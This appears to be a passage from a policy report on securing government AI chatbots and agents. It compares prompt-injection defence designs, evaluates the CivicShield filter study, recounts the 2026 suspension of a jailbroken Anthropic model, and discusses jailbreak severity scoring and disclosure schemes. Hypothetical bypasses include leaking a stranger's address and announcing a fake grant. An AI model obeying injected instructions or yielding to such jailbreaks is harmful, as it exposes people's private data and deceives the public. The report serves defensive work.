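Combining files creates a further problem. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft paper from NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) pose the open question of how to decide how sensitive an agent's combined answer is and whether the user may see it. A caseworker might have permission to open each claimant's file in a town, but not to hold a list of those who have fled a violent partner. A system that checks permissions one file at a time would let the assistant compile that list.

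### Keeping untrusted text away from the tools

Where an assistant needs wide access, designers can instead control what influences its actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action. The designs apply this principle to different degrees.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker may still do | What the user may lose |
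|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Cause a wrong choice from the list | Help with anything not on the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside text | Change the content of a planned action, such as the body of an email | The ability to change course after reading |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about that document | Tasks that depend on reading documents together |
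| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another with no tools reads outside text | Corrupt the text that the second model writes | Plans that depend on what the text contains |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program before reading outside text, and ordinary software runs it | Change the content that the program handles | Tasks that nobody can program in advance |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the removal | Replies that respond to the user's own wording |

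Map-reduce would suit the fraud team, for example when it wants to know which of 3,000 housing claims lack a tenancy agreement. If one model reads all the files and can use tools, an instruction in any file could affect everything it does afterwards. With map-reduce, a model reads each file separately and returns a yes or a no, and ordinary code lists the claims without an agreement. A dishonest landlord could falsify the answer for one claim, but could also do that by sending a forged agreement.

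CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best-known example of the code-then-execute design. A caseworker might ask an assistant of this kind to email a claimant about missing documents. Before opening the file, the model writes a short program:

1. Fetch the claim file.
2. Have a second model, which has no tools, list the missing documents.
3. Send the list to the email address on the official record.

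A planted instruction could make the list wrong, but it couldn't add a step or change the address. CaMeL also tracks how data moves through the program, so a check can treat an address from the official record differently from one in a letter.

*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) groups CaMeL with StruQ because both separate instructions from data. StruQ is one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, but it trains a model to respect that separation, while CaMeL enforces it with software. StruQ's failure is therefore weak evidence that CaMeL would fail too.

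Later researchers have tried to keep more of the agent's flexibility. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems that let an agent read untrusted data but stop that data from reaching certain dangerous destinations. Other systems let people write detailed rules for each tool, and others have a second language model write the rules for each task, based on the user's request. Having a model write the rules saves officials a lot of work, but it suits a caseworker's assistant better than a public chatbot, where the user may be the attacker and the rules would be based on the attacker's own text.

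These designs protect the tools more than the reader. Even a model with no tools can still write a slanted summary for a caseworker.

How much usefulness an agent loses depends on its job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little, because it rarely needs to choose or order its actions based on what strangers have written. They expect an agent that analyses databases to lose more, because it can no longer check whether a result answers the question. Both judgements rest on reasoning rather than counts of completed tasks.

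AgentDojo, a widely used test with 97 tasks and 629 attacks, lets researchers measure both how well an assistant resists attacks and how many tasks it still completes. Its tasks come from areas such as email, banking and travel, so a benefits office would learn more from 100 tasks drawn from its own work. If an unrestricted assistant completed 80 of them and a restricted one completed 72, managers could look at the eight extra failures and decide whether staff should do those tasks by hand.

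### CivicShield

*CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) combines access controls and filters in a seven-layer design specifically for government chatbots. The first layer gives each conversation a digital token that lists which databases the chatbot may query, and nothing anyone types can extend the list. The second benefits assistant uses the same idea. The next four layers clean up and filter messages, compare their meaning with known kinds of attack, track risk over the conversation and look for unusual behaviour. The last two compare answers from several models and pass difficult cases to people.

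Patil simulated only the second to fifth layers, using 716 attacks and 720 harmless messages or conversations. The filters flagged 72.9% of the attacks and 13.8% of the harmless material. That many false alarms would be unacceptable on a public service, so CivicShield blocks what it flags only when there is a further sign of trouble, such as a second suspicious message.

With that rule, wrongful blocks fell to 2.9%, but the share of attacks blocked also fell, to 29.3%. Another 43.6% of attacks were flagged but still passed to the model, leaving the untested layers to deal with them. Patil's comparison with rival systems uses the 72.9% alongside the 2.9%, which makes CivicShield look better than it is, because no single setting achieved both.

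The 2.9% represents 21 of the 720 harmless cases, and all 21 came from the 150 longer conversations about government services. The system therefore blocked 14% of the conversations in the part of the test most like real use. Patil had deliberately put security-related wording into 40% of those conversations, so the rate might be lower in ordinary use. On the other hand, the layer that looks for unusual behaviour had learned what was normal from those same 150 conversations, which should have made it less likely to block them.

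CivicShield did best against attacks that build up over many messages, blocking all 70 that escalated or drifted gradually, but Patil had written those attacks. On JailbreakBench, an independent public set of harmful requests, the filters flagged only 47%. They caught all ten requests about hacking but only four of the ten about fraud and two of the ten about harassment. The main filter compares messages with examples of hacking and similar attacks, so it tends to miss harmful requests that use other vocabulary. It might therefore miss an attacker who politely claims to be a colleague testing the benefits service.

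Patil also sent 30 of the attacks that the filters had missed to TinyLlama, a very small model, which complied with 26. From this, Patil estimated that 23.5% of all attacks would succeed and called the figure an upper bound. That is true only if the untested layers stop every attack that the system flagged but didn't block. A current commercial model would refuse far more attacks than TinyLlama did.

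The simulation provides modest evidence about filters but none about the access controls in the first layer, because it included no records for an attacker to steal. This is unfortunate, because the first layer is probably the best part of the design. Patil expects it to add almost nothing to running costs and to block almost no honest requests, since a token is either valid or invalid. The full system would roughly double the cost of each question, mostly because of the filters and the comparison between models. A department interested in the proposal could build the first layer and decide about the others later.

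### What official bodies ask for

The most direct official advice came in May 2026, when the NCSC and its partner agencies told organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this advice rules out even the second benefits assistant, because benefit records are sensitive. But the agencies also give detailed advice on approving high-impact actions, so they presumably expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks.

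For those organisations, the agencies recommend giving agents little access at first and extending it in stages as evidence accumulates. An agent that meets an uncertain case should stop and refer it to a person. Until standards and tests mature, the agencies favour "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". In its shorter summary, the NCSC adds that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review their actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

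NIST is at an earlier stage. Booth and colleagues mostly ask questions, such as how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and they set no requirements. Their proposed project covers agents that organisations use internally, which would include a caseworker's assistant. It excludes systems that, like GOV.UK Chat, only retrieve documents and answer from them, and it leaves public-facing agents for a possible later phase.

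A second NIST project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, will adapt the US government's main catalogue of security controls to AI. It got its present name in October 2026, after an executive order required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". At that point NIST had posted only an outline for predictive systems, and the versions for assistants and agents were still proposals. Meanwhile, Patil points out that the existing catalogue already includes access enforcement and least privilege. US federal law also requires agencies to apply security controls according to risk.

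Data-protection law also supports narrow access. The UK GDPR requires organisations to use only the personal data they need for a given purpose and to keep it secure. A department would find it hard to justify giving a chatbot access to a million records when each conversation is with one person about one claim.

The same law also complicates logging. The security agencies want organisations to record prompts, tool use, memory and the agent's reasoning, all of which may contain personal details. Patil notes that in the United States, a layer that monitors people's behaviour may fall under the Privacy Act of 1974, and recommends keeping attack patterns instead of raw conversations. A benefits office could meet much of both demands by logging which record the assistant opened, when and for whom, but not the record's contents. Investigators would have less evidence after an attack that changed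 the assistant's wording but not its actions, so the office might also keep full conversations for a short period.

### "Too limited to be useful"

People who build agents object that tight limits defeat the purpose of having one. An agent is valuable because it can handle requests that nobody anticipated, and a fixed list of actions reduces it to a menu. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues partly agree. When they applied the action selector to an assistant that finds and sorts computer files, they concluded that the assistant would lose most of the benefit of using a language model.

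Limits also hurt people whose needs don't fit the usual pattern. A rule that the assistant may open only the signed-in person's record would shut out a daughter who manages her father's benefits or a charity worker helping a client.

The objection is fairly weak for a public benefits assistant. Most claimants want to know about their own claims, which the model can discuss as freely under the second design as under the first. In the daughter's case, the department can record in the database that she may act for her father, and the software can then check that permission like any other. This takes work, but phone staff need the same information before they can talk to her.

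The objection is stronger for staff, whose work often requires wide access and judgement about what to look at next. Some useful tasks won't fit any of the six designs, and a department will have to do them by hand or accept more risk. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on today's kind of model can offer reliable guarantees, and recommend building agents for particular jobs. A benefits office could follow this advice and buy several narrow tools instead of one general assistant. One tool might summarise the open file and another might check claims for missing documents, and neither would need permission to send an email or change a payment.

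## When a discovered bypass should take a service offline

A department that learns of a jailbreak has to decide whether to keep its chatbot running while engineers work on a fix. In the best-known precedent, every user of a commercial product, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, lost access for nearly three weeks in June 2026 after a US government order.

### Nearly three weeks without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, relying largely on classifiers with a wide safety margin to prevent users from accessing the dangerous abilities. The government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to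 the company quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Within three days, US officials had heard that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way past the safeguards. The officials called Anthropic on Friday 12 June. A source close to the company said they gave no details and asked it to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

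The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21pm in Washington. It barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. That evening, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company was cutting off all users to be sure of complying. On 30 June, Anthropic added that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Willison (2026) ran a script that called the model repeatedly until access stopped at 9:59pm, less than five hours after the order.

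On 26 June the department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic trained its new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The department withdrew its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

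### The reasons on record

Officials have given several reasons for the order that don't quite match. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, focused more on the company's conduct. He wrote on X that a trusted partner had reported the jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). An unnamed official told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. The source close to Anthropic denied that the company had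 ever refused to fix anything.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that other departments had not reviewed the order, and that Kessler said they didn't need to. Commerce has not published its evaluation.

The order's legal basis is also in doubt. The department relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies and a rule about military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that in three advisory opinions from 2009 to 2014, the department did not treat remote use of software as an export. A customer with staff in Canada has sued to overturn the order.

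### Whether the bypass was serious enough

Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition. If guardrails are the main thing keeping the public from using such a weapon, officials have good reason to act quickly on any bypass, because nobody can undo a successful attack on a power grid. The argument holds only if the bypass exposed the abilities that make Mythos dangerous.

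Anthropic denied that it had. The company tried the tasks in Amazon's report on other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, down to the small Haiku 4.5, could also write code to exploit one of the flaws. Anthropic argued that recalling models over such narrow findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

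Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that policy specialists reacted with disbelief, though one security researcher said a company that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. Kahn also reported that about 100 security professionals had signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist Anthropic had asked to review Amazon's report, thought the behaviour was valuable to defenders and that any attempt to fix it would weaken the model for them. Anthropic's new classifier partly supports her view, since it stops the technique but also flags more harmless programming requests.

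The public evidence therefore suggests that the bypass was minor, though much of that evidence comes from Anthropic or from someone it asked for help. Officials may still have been right to act before they were sure. A suspension of a day or two to check is easy to defend when the possible harm is enormous. Nearly three weeks is harder to defend, because the most informative check was to give the same tasks to other models, which Anthropic had already begun doing on the day of the order.

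Other jailbreaks have brought no such response. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April. GPT-5.5 was still publicly available in June. In August, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentioned another universal jailbreak that got the newer GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

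The government had asked OpenAI in late June, before the public launch, to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so the request was not a recall. OpenAI released Sol widely on 9 July and said the government had raised no objections, according to AInauten's *OpenAI launches new system the Trump administration initially put on a leash*. By early December 2026, no second order over a jailbreak had come to light. The department sends such letters privately, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains, so the public would know of one only if somebody disclosed it.

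### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how bad the bypass was. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. Reviewers score four things:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information they already have.
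- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The reviewers add up the four scores to get a level. They may then raise it, for instance if no fix is likely soon, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

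Capability gain depends on what other tools are available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have scored high. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. By this reasoning, the Fable 5 bypass would score very low if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right.

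### A rude verse and a stranger's address

Suppose a government runs a benefits assistant that can look up claims, and people find two ways around its guardrails. One makes it write insulting verse about ministers, works on the first try, and has been posted online. The other makes it reveal a stranger's home address, but it takes several messages and only one person knows about it.

Anthropic designed its scale for hacking, so neither case really belongs on it, but a department that wants a ready-made measure might well use it anyway. The scores below come from a rough reading of the draft.

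| Criterion | Insulting verse | Stranger's address |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | None, since anyone can write one | None if only hacking skill counts; some if private information counts |
| Breadth | None, since it helps with no attack | Low, since it works on many records but in one way |
| Ease of weaponisation | High | Medium |
| Discoverability | High | Low |
| Likely level | CJS-0 | CJS-0, or a low level |

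The two bypasses score almost the same, although one produces a verse that embarrasses a minister and the other reveals an address that could help a violent man find his former partner. Reviewers measure what the attacker gains and how easily others could copy the technique. They don't score what the person in the record loses, how many people are in the database or whether anyone can undo the harm. Even a bypass with a low score for discoverability endangers the victim if the person they fled from knows how to use it.

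CNAS proposes different criteria: how many requests a jailbreak works on, whether it keeps working in long conversations and agent tasks, how dangerous the results are, and how many people can reproduce it. These are an improvement because a reviewer could count a leaked address as a dangerous result, but CNAS also had dangerous knowledge in mind rather than private data.

The older Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use for ordinary software flaws, fits better because it rates loss of confidentiality. Microsoft used it to score EchoLeak, the flaw that let one email extract confidential files from its assistant, at 9.3 out of 10. Anthropic modelled its own scale on CVSS, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), but replaced the ratings for damage to a system and its data with capability gain. A department could reasonably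 score the address leak with CVSS and separately record how many people it affects and how exposure could harm them.

### What to switch off

GOV.UK Chat answered about 300 questions a day in its first seven weeks. If the benefits assistant is about as busy, closing it for a day over the insulting verse would leave about 300 questions unanswered to prevent more copies of text that is already online. Engineers should block the wording and leave the service running.

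For the address leak, the department should instead cut the assistant's connection to the records as soon as it has a credible report, and investigate afterwards. If each lookup takes two seconds, an attacker could copy 1,800 records during an hour's delay. The rest of the assistant can keep running, because general questions about benefits don't need the records. Under UK data-protection law, the department would also normally have 72 hours to report the breach to the regulator, and it might have to warn the people affected. If the software already ties every lookup to the signed-in user, the jailbreak exposes only the attacker's own record, and the department doesn't need to cut the connection.

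A harder case is a message that anyone can paste into the assistant to make it announce a grant that doesn't exist. Fraudsters could use it to deceive thousands of people, but the assistant would have no confidential information to leak. Blocking the message is the obvious first step. If reworded versions keep getting through, the department could answer all questions about grants with ordinary search results until it has a better filter. This would annoy honest users, but much less than closing the whole service.

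Someone also has to decide when a service is safe enough to reopen. No one can prove that a jailbreak will never work again, so a department that waits for proof will never reopen the service. A more practical rule would be to reopen once the original attack and a fixed number of variations all fail, provided the fix doesn't block too many legitimate questions. Agreeing on that rule in advance, and on who has the authority to take the service offline outside working hours, would avoid much of the argument that Anthropic and the government had in public.

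### How people report bypasses

Some software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. According to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AISI supported both paid bounties and unpaid disclosure schemes for AI in September 2025, drawing partly on AISI's experience of judging a large red-teaming competition.

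The two bodies want an organisation to look for weaknesses itself and deal with those it finds before it invites reports from the public. It should define what counts as a bypass and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They also warn that sorting through reports can take a lot of work and that having a scheme doesn't by itself make a model safer. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists questions they left open, including how to judge a bypass without knowing where the model is in use. The benefits assistant shows why this is difficult, because the same jailbreak can produce a rude verse in one department and a stranger's address in another. The person who found it may not know which departments use the model.

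Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic, among the leading developers, offered concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure schemes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent the company now called SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Both work for organisations that do this kind of research, so they have an interest in better schemes, but others can easily check the gaps they describe.

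The paid schemes for weapons-related jailbreaks come with strict confidentiality agreements. Participants in Anthropic's scheme need the company's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one it has fixed. Someone who finds a technique through such a scheme may therefore be unable to warn a government that runs the same model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the agreements to let participants tell governments and other affected developers. Eventually, they also want an independent clearing house that would receive reports, grade them and notify everyone affected at once. A similar body, CERT/CC, has coordinated fixes for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that passes reports about AI systems to CERT/CC.

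After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic opened a less restrictive channel on HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws. Reports are unpaid, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement and can also tell other developers about it. The channel covers only hacking. Anthropic excludes leaked system prompts and leaves most fraud to other safeguards, so the message announcing a false grant would probably not qualify.

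A department needs its own channel for reports of bypasses. When one arrives, staff could try the same message on the supplier's plain model and then on the department's chatbot. If it works on both, the department should tell the supplier straight away, since the supplier's other customers may have the same problem. If it works only on the chatbot, the fault is probably in the department's own instructions or filters, and the department can start on a fix without waiting for the supplier. The department would also have to promise not to punish people who test in good faith, because trying to break a chatbot usually violates its terms of use.

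### Relying on one supplier's model

A public service can also go offline because of a jailbreak that has nothing to do with it. The order against Fable 5 reached Anthropic at 10:21pm London time on a Friday, and Willison's access ended at 2:59am on the Saturday. If a British department had built a service on Fable 5, its staff would have woken up to find it broken, with no warning. GOV.UK Chat was almost certainly unaffected, because it was using the older Claude Sonnet 4 in October 2025 and the order did not cover Anthropic's other models.

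It was also harder for governments outside the United States to get the models back. The partial exemption of 26 June went to approved US organisations. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, first to Anthropic's own products. Customers of cloud platforms such as Amazon's, which supplies GOV.UK Chat, were only promised access "as quickly as possible". Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI. Developing a European model would not prevent jailbreaks, but it would let a European government decide how to respond to them.

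US federal agencies faced a version of the same problem in February 2026, when President Trump ordered all of them to stop using Anthropic's models. The order followed a dispute over military contracts and did not involve a jailbreak.

The law firm Steptoe drew the obvious lesson that nothing critical should depend on a single model. Which backup to choose depends on what a department wants to protect against:

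| Backup | Would help if | Might not help if |
|---|---|---|
| An older model from the same company | A government restricts only the newest models, as in June | A government bans the company, as in February |
| A model from another US company | A government bans the first company | The US restricts exports of AI models generally |
| An open-weight model on the department's own computers | Any supplier withdraws its service | Attackers practise on their own identical copy |
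| Ordinary search of official pages | No model is available | People need help with questions that search handles badly |

A backup model needs its own tests before anyone relies on it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to list every tool that calls a model, including tools that switch automatically to the latest version, and to check data-handling rules and testing requirements before moving work to a substitute. For a government chatbot, those checks should include jailbreak tests, because instructions that restrain one model may work less well on another. A department that rushes to replace a jailbroken model could easily expose its chatbot to several new jailbreaks.

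The easiest way to find out whether a backup works is to use it. A department could send a small share of ordinary questions to its second model every week and compare the answers, and once or twice a year switch the main model off for an hour at a quiet time. Falling back to search would be an inconvenience if the assistant only explains published guidance. But if caseworkers use it all day to summarise files, the department would also need enough staff who still know how to read the files themselves.
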